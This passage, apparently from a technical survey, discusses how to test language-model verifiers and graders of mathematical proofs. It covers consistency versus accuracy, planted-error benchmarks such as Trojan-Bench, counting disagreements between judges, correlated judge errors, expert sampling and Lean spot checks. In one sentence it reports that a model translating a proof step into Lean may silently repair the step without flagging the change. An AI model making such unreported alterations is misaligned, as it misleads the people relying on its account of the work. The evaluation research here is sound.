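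The relation is weaker for single answers from the same model. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from the AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. The rank correlation between how often a model's runs agreed and whether its most common answer was right was positive in all 12 comparisons, but it was only 0.20 to 0.59.

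It was weakest for the full GPT-4.1 model on the science questions. That model agreed with itself more than GPT-4.1 mini did but was slightly less accurate. The table lists these results with the earlier ones, and some figures are calculated from the published rates.

| Model and task | What counts as stable | Stable and wrong, as a share of stable | Unstable and wrong, as a share of unstable | Share of errors that are stable |
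|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance questions (Zhang and colleagues) | Agreement of at least 0.8 over rewrites | 6% | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, science questions (Ding) | At least 80% of 50 runs agree | 36% | about 68% | about 46% |
| GPT-4.1, science questions (Ding) | At least 80% of 50 runs agree | 48% | about 65% | about 71% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, competition proofs (Naik and colleagues) | Three runs agree | 12–22% | 33–67% | 37–68% |

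The error rate among stable answers ranges from 6% to 48% and depends heavily on how hard the questions are for the model, so testers have no standard rate to apply to a new verifier.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when there are fewer possible answers, because wrong answers are more likely to match by chance. In Ding's data, agreement was better evidence on the AIME, where answers are integers from 0 to 999, than on questions with four options. A verifier usually has only two possible verdicts, so agreement should be even weaker evidence there. A judge that guessed at random would give three matching verdicts a quarter of the time.

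### Why a rate from solved problems may not carry over

Easy questions can create most of the link between stability and accuracy, because a model tends to answer them both correctly and consistently. Suppose that the 1,000 verdicts in the invented example came from 800 easy steps and 200 hard ones:

| | Stable verdicts | Of these, wrong | Unstable verdicts | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
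| Easy steps | 760 | 20 (3%) | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| Hard steps | 120 | 80 (67%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |

The totals are the same as before, so stable verdicts still look much more reliable overall. On the hard steps, however, stable verdicts are wrong more often than unstable ones. The low error rate may well hold for the routine algebra in a proof of an open problem, but the steps that decide whether the proof works are more likely to be hard.

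A reversal like this has occurred in practice, though in a small sample. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran two small models 64 times on each GPQA Diamond question and grouped the questions by how often the runs agreed. In the group with the most agreement, Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama-3-8B's was right 28.6% of the time, lower than in its own low-agreement group and barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna found no explanation for Llama's result, and the exact figure is uncertain because few questions fell into its high-agreement group.

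Another of Bahuguna's measurements shows how a signal can distinguish easy questions from hard ones without identifying the right answer. It uses the probabilities Qwen assigned to the options when it chose one. Across all questions, a very strong preference for the chosen option (a factor of about 22,000 over the next best) was 5.9 percentage points more common among right answers than wrong ones. Bahuguna detected no such difference between right and wrong answers to the same question.

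The share of stable verdicts that are wrong also depends on the mix of correct and flawed proofs, even if the verifier's behavior doesn't change. Suppose a verifier gives a stable acceptance to 95% of correct proofs and 15% of flawed ones. If half the proofs are correct, about 14% of its stable acceptances are wrong. If only one proof in 20 is correct, as might happen with automated attempts on open problems, 75% are wrong. The false-accept rate is still 15%, but there are now 19 flawed proofs for every correct one.

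In *LemmaBench* (2026), human experts confirmed 67% to 83% of the research-level lemma proofs that a model judge had accepted. Those figures include all acceptances, whether or not they would have been stable. Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample in each new domain before relying on consistency. For a research proof, that means paying experts to check some steps where the verifier's verdict never changed.

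## What can expose a verifier that is consistently wrong?

Rewriting a step without changing its meaning cannot expose an error that the verifier repeats in every version. The tester has to add something else, and each option has drawbacks.

| Addition | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity tests and planted errors | Extra verdicts, and care in writing the changed steps | The premises are consistent, and planted errors resemble real ones |
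| Other verifiers | A verdict from each one on every step | None for proving an error, but different mistakes for trusting agreement |
| Trusted labels | Expert time | The sample is random and the experts are right |
| Formal spot checks | Translating steps into Lean and searching for proofs | The formal statement matches the text |

### Changing the conclusion

One sensitivity test replaces a step's conclusion with an incompatible one. For example, the last step of proof A concludes that 6 divides the product, and the tester might change this to say that the product leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 6. If the premises are consistent, the two conclusions can't both follow from them. If a verifier accepts both, the tester then knows without a step label that it has made at least one false accept. A flip shows only that one of the two verdicts is wrong, and that could be either the acceptance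 or the rejection.

The new conclusion has to exclude the old one. "Divisible by 7" would not do, because 42 is divisible by both 6 and 7.

A verifier can pass this test and still be wrong. If it judges only whether a conclusion is true, it accepts the last step of proof B and rejects the version that says 24 does not divide the product. It passes because it never accepts both. To catch the error, the tester needs a step whose correct label they already know.

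### Planting errors

A planted error is a mistake the tester inserts on purpose. Suppose step 2 of proof A were changed to say that at least two of the three integers are even. That is false for 1, 2 and 3, so a verifier that accepted the step would be making a false accept. Planted errors also work in a proof of an open problem, because a wrong multiplication is wrong whether or not the theorem is true. But they measure how well the verifier detects the tester's mistakes, and don't directly measure anything about the mistakes already in the manuscript.

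The result of testing a verifier with planted mistakes depends on which kinds of mistakes the tester plants. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave general language models each flawed chain of reasoning five times. The models detected every planted contradiction in all five calls, so a test with only contradictions would have made them look nearly perfect as verifiers. But they detected only 42.0% of the omissions even once.

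A rejection also doesn't prove that the verifier found the planted fault. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) planted 553 faults in the evidence for research claims and counted rejections separately from faults found. A deterministic program found all of the faults. Given the same evidence, a language-model judge without a calculator found 61.8%, and one with a calculator found 57.7%. On the 447 cases that both judges completed, the one with the calculator found slightly more faults but gave fewer correct verdicts (383 against 415).

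*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how language models grade university-level proofs, describes graders that identify a fatal error but still award generous partial credit. The tester should therefore decide beforehand whether the written critique or the grade counts as detecting the error.

### Trojan-Bench

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors to test graders of whole proofs, not step verifiers. They started from reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each new version, they picked a random target grade from 0 to 7 and inserted errors that should bring the solution to that grade. Their benchmark, Trojan-Bench, has 48 solutions. The 71 planted errors include 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems and 8 calculation slips.

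Two experts graded the solutions. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences most, was 0.76. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement.

None of the 20 language models reached 0.70 under ordinary prompting, even when given the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best score was 0.53. This lower score is more relevant to an unsolved problem, which has no reference solution. The table gives the average over single runs for six of the models.

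| Grader | Kappa with reference | Kappa without reference | Average grading error with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.6 points too low |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.0 too high |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 | 1.4 too high |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | 1.5 too high |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1.9 too high |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 1.9 too high |

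The last three models did better without the reference. Ospanov and colleagues looked at some of the smaller models and found that they often could not follow the reference solution and made things up. Another possible reason is that each flawed solution is mostly a copy of the reference, so a careless comparison makes it look right.

Taking the most common of 16 grades raised agreement with the reference grades (kappa) by only about 5% over a single run. Much of the error was therefore the same from run to run, though the low temperature setting also kept the runs similar. A new grading method did better. It has the model argue for each possible grade and then compares the arguments, but it needs a reference solution. The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-5, so current models may score higher.

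### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

*Hard2Verify* (2025), which introduced the 200 AI-written solutions mentioned earlier, uses errors that models made naturally. It argues that errors inserted by a language model may not represent these.

Ospanov and colleagues concede that the two differ but argue that they overlap in practice. They trained two Qwen models to grade solutions with planted errors, then tested the models on ordinary model-written proofs that other experts had graded. With a reference solution, kappa rose after training from 0.70 to 0.79 for the smaller model and from 0.80 to 0.81 for the larger one. Without a reference, the larger model's kappa fell from 0.49 to 0.48.

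This is only modest evidence of overlap. The smaller model had been grading about a point too high, and correcting that leniency accounts for roughly two fifths of the fall in its squared error. A model could learn to be stricter from almost any flawed proofs. Also, before training, the same two models had kappas of only 0.02 and 0.36 on the planted errors with a reference, compared with 0.70 and 0.80 on the ordinary proofs. Kappa depends on how widely the grades vary, so these scores aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that Trojan-Bench is much harder to grade.

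A tester can use planted errors to estimate how many natural errors a verifier has missed, but the estimate depends on how closely the two kinds resemble each other. Suppose a verifier finds 80 of 100 planted errors in a manuscript, along with 12 natural ones. If natural errors are equally easy to find, there are about 15 of them and the verifier has missed 3. If it finds only 40% of natural errors, there are about 30 and it has missed 18. Finding planted errors is therefore weaker evidence for a verifier than missing them is against it.

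### Counting disagreements between verifiers

A second verifier may reveal an error that the first repeats in every wording of a step. When two verifiers disagree about whether a step is correct, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30 of 100 steps, they have made at least 30 errors between them, so at least one has made 15 or more and is at most 85% accurate on those steps.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of counting as an alarm. The user states how accurate every judge should be. A program then checks, for every possible number of correct answers of each type, whether all the judges could meet that requirement. If there is no case in which they all could, at least one judge falls short.

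Suppose verifier A accepts 90 of 100 steps and verifier B accepts 30. The user wants each verifier to accept more than half of the correct steps and reject more than half of the incorrect ones. Let c be the unknown number of correct steps.

1. A rejected only 10 steps, so it can have rejected more than half of the 100 − c incorrect steps only if c is above 80.
2. B accepted only 30 steps, so it can have accepted more than half of the correct ones only if c is below 60.
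3. No value of c satisfies both conditions, so at least one verifier fails.

The alarm doesn't show which verifier fails the requirement. Whether it goes off also depends on what the requirement is. Each verifier could still be right on 70 steps, so requiring 70% overall accuracy would not have set it off.

The paper's example seems to be mistaken. GPT-4 and a panel of people each judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first answer, the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that they can't both have been more than 50% accurate on all three types of pair. But the published counts fit an answer key with 4 wins for the first answer, 16 for the second and 5 ties. With that key, GPT-4 gets 3, 10 and 5 right and the panel 4, 16 and 3, so both exceed 50% on every type. The logic of the alarm is still sound, but these counts should not trigger it.

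Verifiers that agree on everything never trigger the alarm, however wrong they are, because their shared verdicts could always be correct. If A and B both accept the last step of proof B, counting their verdicts can't show whether that step is right.

Assuming that verifiers make errors independently gives much stronger conclusions. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) discusses and criticises an earlier method based on this assumption. If two verifiers have error rates e₁ and e₂ and agree on a share a of the steps, independence implies 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). Three verifiers give three such equations, which is enough to solve for all three error rates. If every pair agrees on 82% of steps, the error rates are either all 10% or all 90%.

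Shared errors can make this estimate badly wrong. Suppose all three verifiers misjudge the same 10% of steps and each independently misjudges 10% of the rest. Each is then wrong on 19% of steps, but every pair agrees on 83.8% of them, so the equations give an error rate of about 9%.

### How much does agreement among verifiers count for?

Language models share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for judges that choose the better of two general answers, so its results are not evidence about step verifiers. It used ten judges, made up of five open models with two prompts each. On 1,133 pairs of answers, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206.

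If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the mean of their votes varies as much as the mean of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.206, the equivalent number of independent votes is 10/2.85, or about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation helps little, because this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 4.9. The number describes how much the average vote varies, so it doesn't give the probability that a unanimous verdict is right.

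More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges. Combining six frontier judges with five weaker open ones raised the number to 3.8. But the larger group's majority vote was right on 91.5% of those pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone, so the added independence did not make up for the weaker judges' lower accuracy.

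The average correlation can also hide a problem. Hossain and colleagues found that when a minority of the judges share a weakness, the measured correlation can fall while majority verdicts become less reliable.

A verifier of a different design doesn't necessarily make different mistakes either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language-model judges with decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. Both rated essays, dialogue and other general text. Rao and Callison-Burch took one decision model's 84 most confident errors, 12 from each of seven data sets, and checked the verdicts of three language-model judges on the same items.

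The judges repeated the decision model's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The expected share was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. For a second decision model, the judges repeated 86.5% of the confident errors, against an expected 47.9%. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since 72 of the first model's items had several human raters, and the raters disagreed on 62 of them. Disagreements over a proof step should more often have a definite answer, but nobody seems to have measured repeated errors among step verifiers in this way.

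### Labelling a random sample

Experts can often label a single step even when the problem is unsolved, because checking the step may take only a page of standard algebra. For example, someone can refute the inference at the end of proof B by using 12 as a counterexample, without knowing whether the theorem is true.

A few labels are enough to rule out the extreme cases. In the earlier example, flips alone could not rule out an error rate of 94%. At that rate, three randomly chosen verdicts would all be right only about once in 4,600 tries.

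Setting a useful upper limit on the error rate takes more labels. If a share p of the stable accepted steps is wrong, the probability that 60 drawn at random are all correct is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 5% when p is about 4.9%. So if experts check 60 random steps and find no errors, the error rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. If they find one error, the limit rises to about 8%. To get the limit down to 1%, they would have to check about 300 steps and find no errors.

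Small samples provide much weaker evidence. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) had a language model label the answers of a system that queries databases. Two people agreed with those labels on all ten answers they checked. Even if the ten were a random sample, the labels could still be wrong up to 26% of the time.

The limit applies to steps, not whole proofs. If each step independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, 64% of twenty-step proofs would contain an error. If exactly one of a manuscript's 400 stable accepted steps is wrong, a random sample of 60 will miss it 85% of the time.

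The sample has to come from the unsolved problems themselves, because a verifier's error rate depends on the material. The three frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues' study averaged 92% accuracy on one data set and 71% on another. Sixty clean steps from textbook proofs would support a 5% limit for textbook proofs, but the steps in a research manuscript may be harder or use unfamiliar definitions.

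The draw also has to be random, because an expert who picks the steps will probably pick ones that are quick to check. Dropping the steps that experts can't settle probably skews the sample toward easy steps too. If 5 of the 60 remain unsettled, the cautious choice is to count them as wrong, which raises the limit from 5% to about 17%. Hiding the verifier's verdict from the experts also helps, because knowing that it accepted a step may make them less critical.

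A random sample can contain few hard steps. In the earlier invented example, 120 of the 880 stable verdicts were on hard steps, so a random sample of 60 would contain only about eight. A tester who can identify the hard steps beforehand should both sample them and report their error rate separately.

### Checking selected steps in Lean

Lean can supply some of these labels. The tester writes the step's grounds as hypotheses and its claim as the conclusion, then searches for a proof of the statement and a proof of its negation. Either proof settles the formal statement, but the step stays unlabelled if the search finds neither. This takes far less work than formalising a whole paper, although a research-level step may depend on definitions not yet written in Lean.

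The label is only as good as the translation. There are two natural ways to write the last step of proof B:

1. For every integer x, if 4 and 6 divide x, then 24 divides x.
2. For every integer n, if 4 and 6 divide n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3), then 24 divides it.

The first is false, because x = 12 is a counterexample. The second is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it that never uses the hypotheses about 4 and 6. A tester who chose the second version would label an invalid inference correct. A language model doing the translation may also repair the step without flagging the change, as happened in the experiments on formalising altered proofs.

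In *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, Miranda (2026) argues that Lean should check proofs and that judges should assess only whether the formal theorem is the intended one, because no formal check can determine that. This makes sense for a reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. It's less helpful for testing a step verifier, which must check whether the written argument works.

Sensitivity tests can catch some bad translations. If the translated hypotheses contradict each other, Lean can prove any conclusion from them, so a tester can check for this by also trying to prove the conclusion's negation. *SWE-Proof* (2026) uses a related check on formal specifications for software. Each specification had to reject the program from before a known bug was fixed, and they rejected all 1,709 faulty programs. A specification that passes this check can still miss some other requirement.

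Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the text. Language models can help the reader but not replace them. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), two models looked for mismatches between informal problems and their Lean versions. They found most of the errors but also raised many false alarms, and they were least reliable at judging whether the Lean code preserved the mathematical intent.

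Steps that are easy to formalise are probably also easier to judge, so Lean labels can't represent the whole random sample. Suppose Lean confirms 40 of 60 sampled steps and the other 20 can't be formalised. The 40 labels put an upper bound of about 7% on the error rate, but only for formalisable steps. The tester still needs experts to check the other 20.
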